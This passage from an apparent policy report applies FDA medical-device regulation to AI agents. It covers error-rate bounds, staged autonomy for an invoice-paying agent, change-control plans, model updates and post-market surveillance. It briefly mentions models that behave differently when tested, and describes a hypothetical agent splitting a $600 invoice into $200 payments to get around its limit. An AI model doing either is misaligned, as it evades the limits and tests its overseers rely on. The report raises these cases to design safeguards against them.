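If the AI makes an error in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the highest error rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time. They solve

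(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate after *n* cases with no errors.

The bound assumes that the physician catches every error. If the physician catches only 40% of them, as the clinicians in the earlier hospital example did, the bound is 3/(0.4*n*), or 7.5/*n*.

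| Cases with no errors found | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 7.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.025% |

Even if Nolla's AI has a perfect record when it starts to prescribe without prior approval, its true error rate could still be 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription before a physician looked at it. That risk seems acceptable for acne cream as a way to learn more, but it would be far too high for clot-dissolving drugs.

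The regulator also has to decide in advance what happens after an error. If the company can restart the count after each error, it will eventually get a run without errors by luck. An AI with a 3% error rate will get 100 cases in a row right after about 670 cases on average. The regulator should keep the error in the count and ask for more cases. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases with no errors, 475 with one, or 630 with two.

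### Harms that a clean run can't exclude

The most obvious gap in testing is that it can miss rare disasters. An AI that kills one patient in 10,000 has a 95% chance of treating 500 patients without a death. A regulator would need 30,000 cases without a death to put the upper bound on the death rate at one in 10,000, and Nolla may not treat that many people during its pilot.

A good overall result can also hide a high error rate in a small group, and the patients who need the most care are often in such groups. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 2% of patients are pregnant, the first 500 will include about ten pregnant women. Even if the AI treats all ten correctly, its error rate for pregnant patients could be as high as 26%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30% because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

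Some harms appear only later. A physician who reviews a prescription the same day can see that the drug suits the description, but not that the patient will have a bad reaction in three weeks or that the spots were not acne. The pilot should follow patients up, because the AI and the physician can agree and both be wrong.

The bound also applies only to the conditions under which the AI was evaluated. The first 500 patients may be younger, healthier or more honest about their symptoms than the next 5,000. The company may change the model, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Finally, the formula assumes that errors are independent. If the AI relies on a single drug list, one faulty update to that list can cause hundreds of errors in a day, even after a clean record.

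### Stages for an agent that pays invoices

A regulator outside medicine should start from the loss it is willing to accept and work back to the number of test cases. Suppose the earlier invoice agent, with its enforced $200 limit, makes 2,000 payments a month, and the company can accept losing $400 a month. That is two complete losses, or an error rate of 0.1%. Testing for that rate would require 3,000 payments without an error. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors, the number rises to 3,750, or nearly two months of work.

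The agent can start making some payments by itself before the two months are up. An error costs much less while staff can still recall the payment, so the regulator might accept an upper bound of 1% at first. With the same reviewers, establishing that bound takes 375 payments.

| Stage | What the agent does | What people do | Requirement for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pays invented invoices in a copy of the payment system | Plant duplicate invoices, false bank details and tool faults | A minimum score on each kind of fault |
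| Shadow | Proposes payments for real invoices | Pay the invoices themselves and compare | No unexplained differences over a full month |
| Approval | Prepares real payments | Approve each one | 375 payments with no errors found |
| Same-day review | Makes the payments | Check each one in time to recall it | 3,750 payments with no errors found, including those from the approval stage |
| Sampling | Makes the payments | Check a random sample and anything unusual | None |

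A company could use the shadow stage more fully here than a hospital could, because most invoices need only one decision.

The regulator should count each kind of payment separately. If 1% of invoices are in a foreign currency, 3,750 payments will include only about 38 of them, and the upper bound on their error rate is around 10% after allowing for missed errors. Human review could move to sampling for ordinary invoices while a person continues to approve each foreign-currency one.

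Some actions should never move past the approval stage. Fraudsters often use a new supplier or a change of bank details, and they will adapt to whatever the agent did during testing, so its past record is weak evidence of how it will handle the next attempt. The same goes for raising the payment limit or switching off an alert.

The regulator also needs rules for moving an agent back to closer supervision. After a payment to the wrong supplier, all payments of that kind could require approval again, and a rise in errors among the sampled payments could bring back same-day review. The company has to keep enough trained reviewers to take over again, which reduces the savings from the later stages. If it can't, the agent shouldn't move beyond same-day review.

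## Approving an agent's future changes in advance

Staged testing produces evidence about one version of an agent. If the developer then rewrites the agent's instructions or replaces its model, those 3,750 payments without an error are evidence about software the company no longer uses. The regulator could require new tests and a new review for every change, but most developers change their software far more often than a regulator could review it.

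FDA has the same problem with devices. The maker of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) clearance before it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, it only has to keep records. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* puts the median clearance time for AI devices cleared in 2025 at 142 days, so a company that retrained its model every month would have four newer versions by the time FDA cleared the first. But a fixed model gradually becomes less accurate as patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment change, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article about the similar European rules. Makers often freeze their models anyway because reassessment costs so much.

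In a change-control plan, submitted with the first application, a device maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. FDA approves the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without asking again.

### The law and the guidance

In December 2022, more than three years after FDA proposed these plans, Congress gave them an explicit legal basis by adding section 515C to the device statute (*Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*). FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and finalized it in December 2024 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found few differences between the two versions. The most noticeable was that the final version covers all AI, not only machine learning. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025.

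A regulator of agents could copy Section 515C's requirement that a device be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. This prevents a company from selling a weak product on the promise that an update will fix it.

The other safeguard limits which version of a device can serve as a predicate for 510(k) clearance. A competitor must compare its product with the version FDA reviewed, not with a version the maker later changed under its plan, unless FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission. Without this limit, a competitor could start from the changed version, add its own plan, and end up far from anything FDA had examined.

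### The three parts of a plan

In the first part, the description of modifications, FDA recommends listing a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. For each change, the maker states whether a person or the software itself will introduce it, whether all customers will get the same version, and how often to expect updates. FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, but regards them as more complex and suggests setting firm limits on what the software may change.

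The modification protocol is the longest part. It explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change, under four headings:

- **Data management:** where new data will come from, and how the maker will keep test data away from the people who develop the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the software may change, and what will trigger retraining.
- **Performance evaluation:** the tests, the statistical methods and the passing scores, all of which the maker sets in advance.
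- **Update procedures:** how the maker will install the change, tell users about it and watch for problems afterwards.

If a change fails its tests and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker has to record the failure and abandon the change.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the planned changes. The maker compares the device with and without each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them. Changes that are safe alone can be harmful together. For example, one update might make an alarm less sensitive to brief dips in oxygen, and another might average the readings over a longer period. With both, the alarm could miss a real emergency.

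In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original's. The retrained model passes the tests, and the maker releases the update without going back to FDA.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real example involving Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease. Its maker updated the software under a plan that FDA had approved with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on test patients whose data had not been used in training. The maker also had to check that it was no worse than the previous version in particular groups of patients.

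### What a plan can't include

A planned change has to keep the device within its intended use. FDA also expects to reject most plans to change a device's indications (the conditions and patients it is for) because it finds such changes hard to assess in advance.

FDA's examples show how narrow advance approval can be. A maker of software that analyzes skin lesions may extend it to new smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's specifications, but it needs a new submission to use a heat-sensing camera or to offer the software directly to patients. In the intensive-care example, the retrained model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are no worse than before, and it can also predict instability before it starts. The maker still needs a new submission to advertise that ability, because the plan contained no method for testing it.

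The maker also has to follow the approved method. In another example, a company makes a change that is in its plan but has to use a different standard for the correct answers in its tests than the plan specified, and FDA would probably require a new submission. Selling a device after a significant departure from the plan is illegal, and FDA can seize the product or go to court to stop its sale.

The guidance has a gap where one AI model tests another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that FDA asks for independent test data but sets no accuracy standard for a language model that acts as the judge. The problem is worse if the developer also uses the judge to choose among updates, because the chosen update may be the one that benefits most from the judge's mistakes. The paper recommends that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update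 selected this way. For agents, the equivalent would be for people to check actual outcomes, such as whether the right supplier got the money.

### How many devices have plans

The governance paper *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the change-control plan "the standout" of the FDA's system for AI devices, but few companies use one.

| Period | AI devices FDA authorized | Devices with a plan | Share |
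|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 168 | 28 | 17% |
| 2025 | 295 | 30 | 10% |
| April to June 2026 | 86 | 12 | 14% |

The 2024 figures come from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, and the others from Innolitics, including its *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). These sources may have counted differently, so the drop after 2024 may not be real, but none of the figures suggests that plans are becoming standard. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Dabek and colleagues, in a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, found that most makers of AI devices did not use plans between 2023 and 2025 and called this a "missed opportunity".

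One reason may be the work involved. *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports lawyers' warnings that companies shouldn't underestimate the time a plan takes. A company also has to know what it will want to change before it has sold anything. There are alternatives to a plan, such as the Special 510(k), a shorter procedure for companies that modify their own devices. Twelve of the clearances between April and June 2026 used it. According to Innolitics, these companies changed things like the software's outputs and the patients it was for, which would often be too large a change for a plan to cover.

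Agent developers would probably use plans more, because they update their products more often. But they are less able to predict what they will want to change next year.

### Japan and the European Union

Japan has had a similar scheme, known as IDATEN, since 2020. A company asks the authorities to confirm its plan and then notifies them before each change. An American company can usually make a planned change without notifying the FDA. The Japanese approach seems better for agents because it takes the developer little work and gives the regulator a list of what changed and when. If several companies report strange behavior in the same week, the regulator can check whether they all installed the same update.

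The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and the technical documents describe it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't state how detailed the description must be. The Act's concept of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in EU device law, so a company could have to judge the same update by two different tests.

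The Act's rule also covers high-risk systems outside medicine, such as those used in hiring and credit. However, providers of these systems usually carry out the conformity assessment themselves. No outside body would approve their lists of future changes, so a provider could write a vague list and treat almost any update as planned.

The European Commission's proposed revision of its device regulations would add change-control plans to EU law too. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that companies often can't foresee the changes that innovative AI will need. More countries may soon adopt such plans anyway. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized principles for regulators that want to introduce them.

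### What UpDoc may change

When FDA cleared UpDoc's conversational insulin calculator on December 23, 2025, it also approved a change-control plan. FDA's decision summary refers to "six categories of modifications" but lists only five. UpDoc's own summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, also lists five.

| Category | Examples of permitted changes |
|---|---|
| Default values and definitions | The default glucose target, the number of readings in an average, the highest dose a clinician can set, and which symptoms suggest low blood sugar |
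| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins and updated dose ranges |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting and sliding scales |
| Interface | Spanish or Mandarin instructions and new screen layouts |
| Data entry | New glucose monitors and voice commands |

UpDoc must run automated tests on every change, and all of them must pass. Medical experts must review the change, and UpDoc must test it with users if the risk calls for it. Readings the app imports from another source must exactly match the values a patient would have typed in. No change may alter the core clinical decision-making, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. UpDoc must also tell patients and clinicians about changes through the app, the clinicians' website and updated instructions.

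A 100% pass rate is a reasonable requirement for a fixed formula, because a tester can work out the correct dose in advance. But UpDoc writes the tests, so the requirement is only as strict as those tests.

Changing a setting can change a patient's dose even if the formula stays the same. Suppose the target range is 80 to 130 and a patient's last seven readings are 110 six times and then 200. All seven average 123, which is within the range. If UpDoc changes the setting so that the app averages only the last three readings, the result is 140, and the app may raise the dose. A regulator should therefore ask developers to test how a new setting affects the final output, as well as whether the calculation is correct.

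None of the five categories covers replacing the app's language model, and neither summary discusses it. The full plan may include more detail. If it doesn't, and UpDoc wants to switch models, the company has to decide whether the switch could significantly affect safety. If it could, UpDoc needs a new clearance.

If a patient says "one fifteen" and the new model records 150, the calculator will correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number. Two of the app's other features would limit the harm. The app can't change a dose by more than 20% at a time unless the clinician sets a different limit. It also locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover.

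UpDoc did no clinical testing before clearance, so it has no trial result to compare a new model with. The company could still record patients with different accents reading out thousands of numbers, and count how many the old and new models get wrong. But it couldn't promise a model that makes no mistakes, because even if a model got 3,000 numbers right without an error, its true error rate could be as high as 0.1%.

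### A plan for the invoice agent

A regulator could ask for a similar plan from the developer of the invoice agent, which pays known suppliers up to $200.

| Planned change | Tests before release | Reason to restore the old version | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a new invoice layout | 300 invoices with that layout and no wrong amount or account | Any wrong payment for such an invoice | Affected customers, on release |
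| Import records from another accounting program | 1,000 records that exactly match the originals | Any mismatch | Affected customers, on release |
| Revise the agent's instructions | The full test set, compared with the original and current versions | A wrong payment, or a clear fall in the share of invoices it completes | All customers and the regulator, a week ahead |
| Move to a newer model from the same supplier | The full test set, planted fraud and tool faults, then a month of same-day review | The same, or any attempt to get around a limit | All customers and the regulator, 30 days ahead |

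Changes that increase the harm the agent can do, such as a higher payment limit or permission to edit bank details, should always need a new application. They are equivalent to changing a device's intended use.

The FDA only asks makers whether they will have criteria for rolling back an update, "if applicable". A regulator of agents should require them. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for clinical AI, includes a register of components with a log of changes and a way to undo each one. The invoice agent's register should record each version's model, instructions, tools, permissions and limits as a set. If staff restore only the old model and keep the new instructions, they create a combination that nobody has tested.

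Restoring the old version doesn't get any money back, so the developer also needs to be able to give customers a list of all payments made since the update in time for the bank to recall them.

The developer should also release planned changes one at a time. Each of the four changes in the table can be present or absent, which makes 16 possible versions. Testing all 16 would be expensive. If the developer releases several changes together and something goes wrong, staff won't know which one to undo.

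### How many tasks a new version must pass

Suppose the invoice agent now completes 95% of invoices and passes the other 5% to staff. The regulator will accept a new version if its success rate is no more than 2 percentage points lower. (Wrong payments need their own, much stricter test, because handing an invoice to a person does little harm.)

A small test can't distinguish a slightly worse version from an unlucky one. If each version handles 100 invoices, the new one could easily score 3 points lower by chance. The regulator therefore has to choose two error rates. Here, a version that really is 2 points worse should have only a 5% chance of passing, and a version that is just as good as the old one should have an 80% chance. Statisticians call the 80% figure the test's power. The number of tasks for each version is

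*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate, and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The term 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 measures how much chance affects the difference between the two versions, and 0.02 is the margin. With 1,470 tasks each, the new version passes if it scores no more than about 0.7 points below the old one. This limit is stricter than the 2-point margin because the test allows for chance.

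| Test | Tasks for each version |
|---|---|
| Margin of 2 points | 1,470 |
| Margin of 1 point | 5,870 |
| Margin of 2 points, with up to ten attempts | 2,770 |
| Margin of 2 points, both versions on the same tasks | About 620 |

Halving the margin makes the test four times as large. Testing both versions on the same invoices makes the test much smaller, because the developer can concentrate on the invoices where the results differ. The figure of 620 assumes that the two versions' results differ on 4% of invoices.

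The row for ten attempts covers developers who submit repeatedly. If a developer submits ten versions that are all 2 points worse, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the ordinary test. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% error rate among the ten attempts, which requires about 2,770 tasks for each version. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses the related problem of limiting false findings over the whole life of an AI analyst that keeps changing. The test tasks also become less useful with repeated use, because the developer learns what they contain. FDA asks makers how they will prevent this, and an agent developer could replace some of the tasks for each test.

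Small losses can also add up if the regulator compares each version only with the one before. A version that is half a point worse than the last passes more than half the time, and ten such updates would bring the success rate down from 95% to 90% without any test showing a problem. Ten updates that each lose 2 points would bring it down to 75%, but that is very unlikely, since each has only a 5% chance of passing.

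FDA's answer is to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. The comparison with the original stops the gradual decline, and the comparison with the most recent version protects improvements. If the agent had reached 98%, an update that took it back to 94% would be within 2 points of the original but would leave staff with three times as many unfinished invoices.

The original version may become unavailable, especially if the supplier withdraws the model it uses, so the developer should save that version's results on a fixed set of tasks. The regulator could also require the true success rate to be above a minimum, such as 93%. With the same error rate and power, testing a version whose true success rate is 95% against that minimum takes about 910 tasks and doesn't require the original version.

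### When the supplier changes the model

Many agent developers don't control the model their product depends on. FDA's 2026 discussion paper distinguishes between changes the device maker introduces, changes that occur as a model keeps evolving in use, and updates by the foundation model's supplier. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is considering responses that range from internal records to FDA authorization before a change takes effect.

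A supplier's update can affect more than accuracy. Hall Render notes that the foundation model may determine when a product refuses a request and how it formats its answers, while the device maker may know little about how the model works. A new model might refuse to process invoices for pesticides because they mention poison. It might also write "1.500" where the old one wrote "1500", which the payment system might read as one and a half dollars.

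A better model can also cause problems. Suppose the old model passed a $600 invoice to staff because it was over the $200 payment limit, but the new one splits it into three payments of $200. The ordinary test would count this as a success and raise the agent's score. The developer has to test separately for attempts to get around limits, and the payment system should limit the total paid for each invoice.

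The developer's best protection is version pinning, which means using a specific version of the model until the developer chooses to switch. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate pinning and notice of changes with their suppliers. The notice has to be long enough for testing. At 2,000 invoices a month, collecting 1,470 new ones takes about three weeks, and the developer then needs time to fix any problems found in testing. A regulator could require suppliers to keep both the old and new models available for 90 days.

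A developer can't pin a model forever, because suppliers withdraw old models. The supplier may also have to fix a security flaw at once, or it may change a safety filter that runs alongside the pinned model. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a performance test every night to detect changes that the supplier didn't announce. This catches large changes much better than small ones. Suppose the developer runs 100 tasks a night and investigates after 11 or more failures. If the success rate falls from 95% to 85%, the test raises an alarm on about nine nights in ten. If it falls to 93%, the test does so on only about one night in 11. Even if the rate stays at 95%, the developer will get about four false alarms a year.

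If the model changes without notice, the agent should go back to requiring approval for every payment until the new version has passed its tests. The developer also needs a fallback that doesn't use the model. For invoices this is easy, because staff can pay them by hand. If nobody else in the company knows how to do the agent's job, the agent shouldn't depend on a model that its supplier can change without notice.

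It is doubtful whether a plan can cover a new foundation model, because FDA wants planned changes to be specific and "whatever the supplier releases next" is not specific. But FDA also accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. For an agent that pays small invoices, thorough tests followed by a month of same-day review seem good enough. For an agent that could do severe harm, the regulator should treat a new model as a new product, because the earlier tests may not cover the ways the new model can fail.

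### A confidential file on the model

Device makers often can't tell FDA much about a foundation model because its supplier keeps the details secret. FDA is asking about a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", which would let the supplier send confidential information straight to FDA. Device makers could then refer to that information in their applications with the supplier's permission. FDA already accepts master files for other parts of medical devices.

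According to Innolitics, the file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups of patients and its safeguards. It could also include the supplier's commitments to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorize the model for any medical use. Device makers would still have to show that their own products are safe and effective.

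One file could avoid a lot of repetition if 200 products use the same model. A regulator that learned of a fault in the model could also find all the products that refer to the file. But FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are a small part of their business, and a file that lists a model's failures could be embarrassing if it leaked. Innolitics thinks that suppliers might compete for medical customers by offering such a file.

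A supplier's commitments about updates are more useful to a regulator than a description of its model's architecture. The regulator can't predict from the number of layers in a model whether the next version will misread an invoice, but 90 days' notice gives the developer time to test it. The developer also has to know about these commitments, so they belong in its contract with the supplier as well as in a confidential file. The regulator could then make them a condition of approving the agent. Developers would have to choose suppliers that offer them, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to do so.

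## Finding failures after release

Even a well-tested update can fail in ways its tests didn't cover, and then the regulator depends on someone noticing. Device law gives that job mostly to manufacturers and hospitals, through a reporting system that developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants.

### How a report reaches FDA

Suppose a hospital patient dies of sepsis after an FDA-cleared alarm stays silent, and the hospital suspects the alarm contributed. The duties in FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* depend on who knows about the event and how serious the outcome was.

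| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that hurt nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | To FDA within 30 days | To FDA within 30 days | To FDA within 30 days, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
| Hospital | To FDA and the maker within 10 working days | To the maker within 10 working days | No duty |

The maker has five working days to report if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. It must also evaluate every complaint to decide whether the event is reportable. Doctors' offices have no duty to report.

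The malfunction rule is the most useful part of the reporting rules for overseeing AI agents because it covers near misses. But a maker often learns about a malfunction from a hospital, and if an alarm misses a case of sepsis that a nurse then spots in time, the hospital doesn't have to report the failure.

For decades these reports went into a public database called MAUDE. In March 2026 FDA launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which combines reports on drugs, devices, food and other products. FDA had been processing about six million reports a year across seven databases. Chen (2026) writes in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* that the device reports have moved to the new system and the public can see new ones within about a day, but the reporting duties have not changed.

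After a report, the maker investigates, and FDA can ask for more information or inspect the company. If the product is at fault, the maker may recall it. For software, a recall often means that the maker installs a correction while customers keep the device. Makers start nearly all recalls themselves, although FDA can order one.

FDA can also demand evidence without waiting for reports. According to FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies*, section 522 of the device statute lets the agency order the maker of a Class II or III device to study it if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. FDA can do this when it clears the device or at any later time. The maker then has 30 days to submit a plan and 15 months to start the study, according to MedDeviceGuide. A company that updates its software every month could have replaced 15 times the version that worried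 FDA before the study began. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a proposal from the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, reports that FDA has also acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand these studies much.

The European Union relies less on individual events. A maker must have a surveillance plan and actively collect data about its device. It must update a safety report every year for class IIb and III devices, and every two years for class IIa devices. It generally has 15 days to report a serious incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and public health threats. It must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could change the balance of benefit and risk. That duty suits AI well, because a small increase in ordinary errors may be the only sign that a model is getting worse.

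The Commission's proposed revision would loosen some of these rules. Gleiss Lutz, a law firm, says makers of class IIb and III devices would update their safety reports every two years, and makers of class IIa devices only when necessary. The 15-day deadline would become 30 days for incidents unless they involve death, serious deterioration in health or a public health threat. A&O Shearman says makers of devices in the higher classes would still have to update their reports in the first year after certification. Keeping the first-year update is sensible because many recalls of AI devices happen early.

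### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a laboratory system that identifies microbes, and the other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. (The paper also puts more than 98% of the reports in fewer than five devices, but its own table doesn't support that: the four largest product categories have 82%.)

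The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so this concentration doesn't show that the two products are dangerous. Their makers may have more customers or report more carefully. A product with ten reports from ten million uses is probably safer than one with two reports from a thousand uses.

The reports also lack basic facts, and those on AI devices lack more than most.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices generally |
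|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Even fields that are filled in can mislead. Two of the 943 reports recorded deaths of people who used the glucose meter, but the relatives who reported them did not connect either death to the device. Another report recorded an injury after heart-scan software missed a problem. The company investigated and found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake. A hospital monitoring platform had only two reports, both recorded as malfunctions, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Sorting the database by number of reports or by deaths would put the monitoring platform last.

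*From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices. Only 16% of the reports described actual harm, and 4% described near misses. These percentages can't be used to estimate how often AI harms patients, because they cover only what people chose or were required to report.

Researchers also have trouble finding reports that involve AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that device naming systems have no codes for AI, so the research team had to screen reports by hand. They tried language-processing software, but it wasn't accurate enough. A regulator of agents could avoid this problem by giving every agent a registration number and requiring that number on each report.

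### How soon makers recall AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate earlier research had found for all 510(k) devices. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the recalls. At the end of the study, 108 were unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

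In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied largely the same devices with different matching methods and found that 43 of 903 had been recalled. The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days, or about 15 months.

Both studies examined whether devices with weaker evidence had more recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. In the later study, makers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences, the clearest remaining comparison was for devices whose records didn't show whether a study had been done. Their estimated risk of recall was 39% higher, but the plausible range was from 16% lower to 3.5 times as high. The evidence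 therefore points towards more testing before release, but doesn't establish that it would prevent recalls.

Hardware complicates the comparison, because makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of standalone software. Some of these recalls were for faults unrelated to AI. Makers of standalone software may also fix problems in routine updates that they never label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues could not count these fixes.

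Ren and colleagues searched the American database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Their search by product name probably missed some reports, but makers must also have found many of these faults in other ways, such as their own testing. If so, a regulator that watched only the reports would have had no warning of about half the recalls.

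### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure in hospital AI was discovered without an incident report. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had published a large test of it. The FDA had not reviewed the model.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the threshold they used, it identified only 33% of the patients with sepsis. It would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and about seven in eight of those alerts would have been for patients who didn't have sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. A coin toss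 would score 50%, and Epic's own figures had been between 76% and 83%.

Epic disputed the findings and released a revised model in 2022, advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024 the FDA authorized its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, another company's Sepsis ImmunoScore. The US health department also began requiring suppliers of certified health-record software to provide information about their predictive models, similar to a nutrition label, but in December 2025 it proposed dropping that requirement.

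With these changes, hospitals learn more about a model before they switch it on. They still have no general duty to compare every prediction with what later happened to the patient, as the Michigan researchers did. Without that comparison, each case the model misses looks like an ordinary case of sepsis that was hard to spot.

### Why the forms miss wrong answers and drift

A nurse can see that a pump has stopped, but a wrong risk score looks exactly like a right one. Babic and colleagues describe software that predicts an 80% chance of a disease in a patient who turns out not to have it. This may not be an error, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if the software gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. No single case proves this, and the report form has room for only one case at a time.

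Doctors may also ignore bad software. If a triage tool doesn't help, they work around it and are unlikely to report it as useless. The maker may hear nothing and conclude that its customers are satisfied.

Drift, a change in performance over time, is even harder to report because it doesn't happen on a specific date. It can occur even when the model stays exactly as FDA cleared it. The patients may change, as when a model built with data from obese younger men starts to assess older men who aren't obese. Or the meaning of the data may change, so that the same test result no longer implies the same risk. An invoice agent could have both problems if its customers started to buy more from abroad and one country changed its tax codes.

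Babic and colleagues propose that makers send FDA an update every quarter if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions in which people use the device. Makers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. This would fill some of the gap, but a maker can only report changes it knows about. A hospital might switch to a cheaper laboratory without thinking to tell its software supplier.

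Developers can detect changes in inputs faster than changes in accuracy. The invoice agent's developer can see on the same day that foreign invoices have risen from 1% to 5% of the total, but may need weeks to learn whether the agent paid them correctly. The developer should respond to the increase by checking more foreign invoices, although the agent may be handling them well.

### Whether existing quality rules are enough

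In its 2025 *Request For Public Comment*, which proposed no new rules, FDA asked how companies and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It noted that most evaluation relies on old data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked which measures people used, where the data came from, what triggered a closer look, and how they combined human review with automated monitoring.

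FDA received more than 100 comments. Device makers mostly replied that the existing quality rules suffice. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association pointed out that these rules already require a company to collect feedback, handle complaints, deal with products that don't meet their specifications, and make improvements (RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the clauses). AdvaMed, a larger trade group, warned that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation.

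They have a point about duplication. A company with a good quality system already has people who read complaints and a procedure for fixing faults, and a separate system for AI would need the same people. But most of the existing duties start with a complaint, a known fault or a design change. Lenz notes that the quality rules require a company to re-verify a released product when it changes the design, but that performance can drift even when nobody has changed anything.

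The manufacturers' association also suggested that locked models, which don't learn after release, may not need monitoring. But a locked model does need monitoring if its surroundings can change. The Epic model wasn't learning from the patients in Michigan, and it still performed much worse there than one would expect from Epic's figures.

Hospitals supported monitoring AI devices but wanted the makers to do it, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association said that small and rural hospitals may not have the staff to do it. It also asked FDA to add AI-specific risks to its report forms. Patients wanted to know when AI affects their care, and asked FDA to count burdens that the usual measures rarely capture, such as extra visits and tests.

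Finding failures after release requires both the maker, which has the statistical skills and can compare hospitals, and the hospital, which has the records of what happened to each patient. Coleman and Pencina suggest a shared registry in which software at each hospital summarizes the results and sends only the totals, so patients' records stay at the hospital. They would limit the registry to devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could do real harm. Some of these devices would repeat their original tests, less often if they stayed stable, and others would need continuous monitoring of their results.

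Their registry would be voluntary, and they expect makers to join for fear of lawsuits and damaged reputations. Some surely would, but a maker with a weak product has the most to lose from a comparison between hospitals, so a voluntary registry may miss the products that most need to be in it.

### Trading evidence before release for monitoring afterwards

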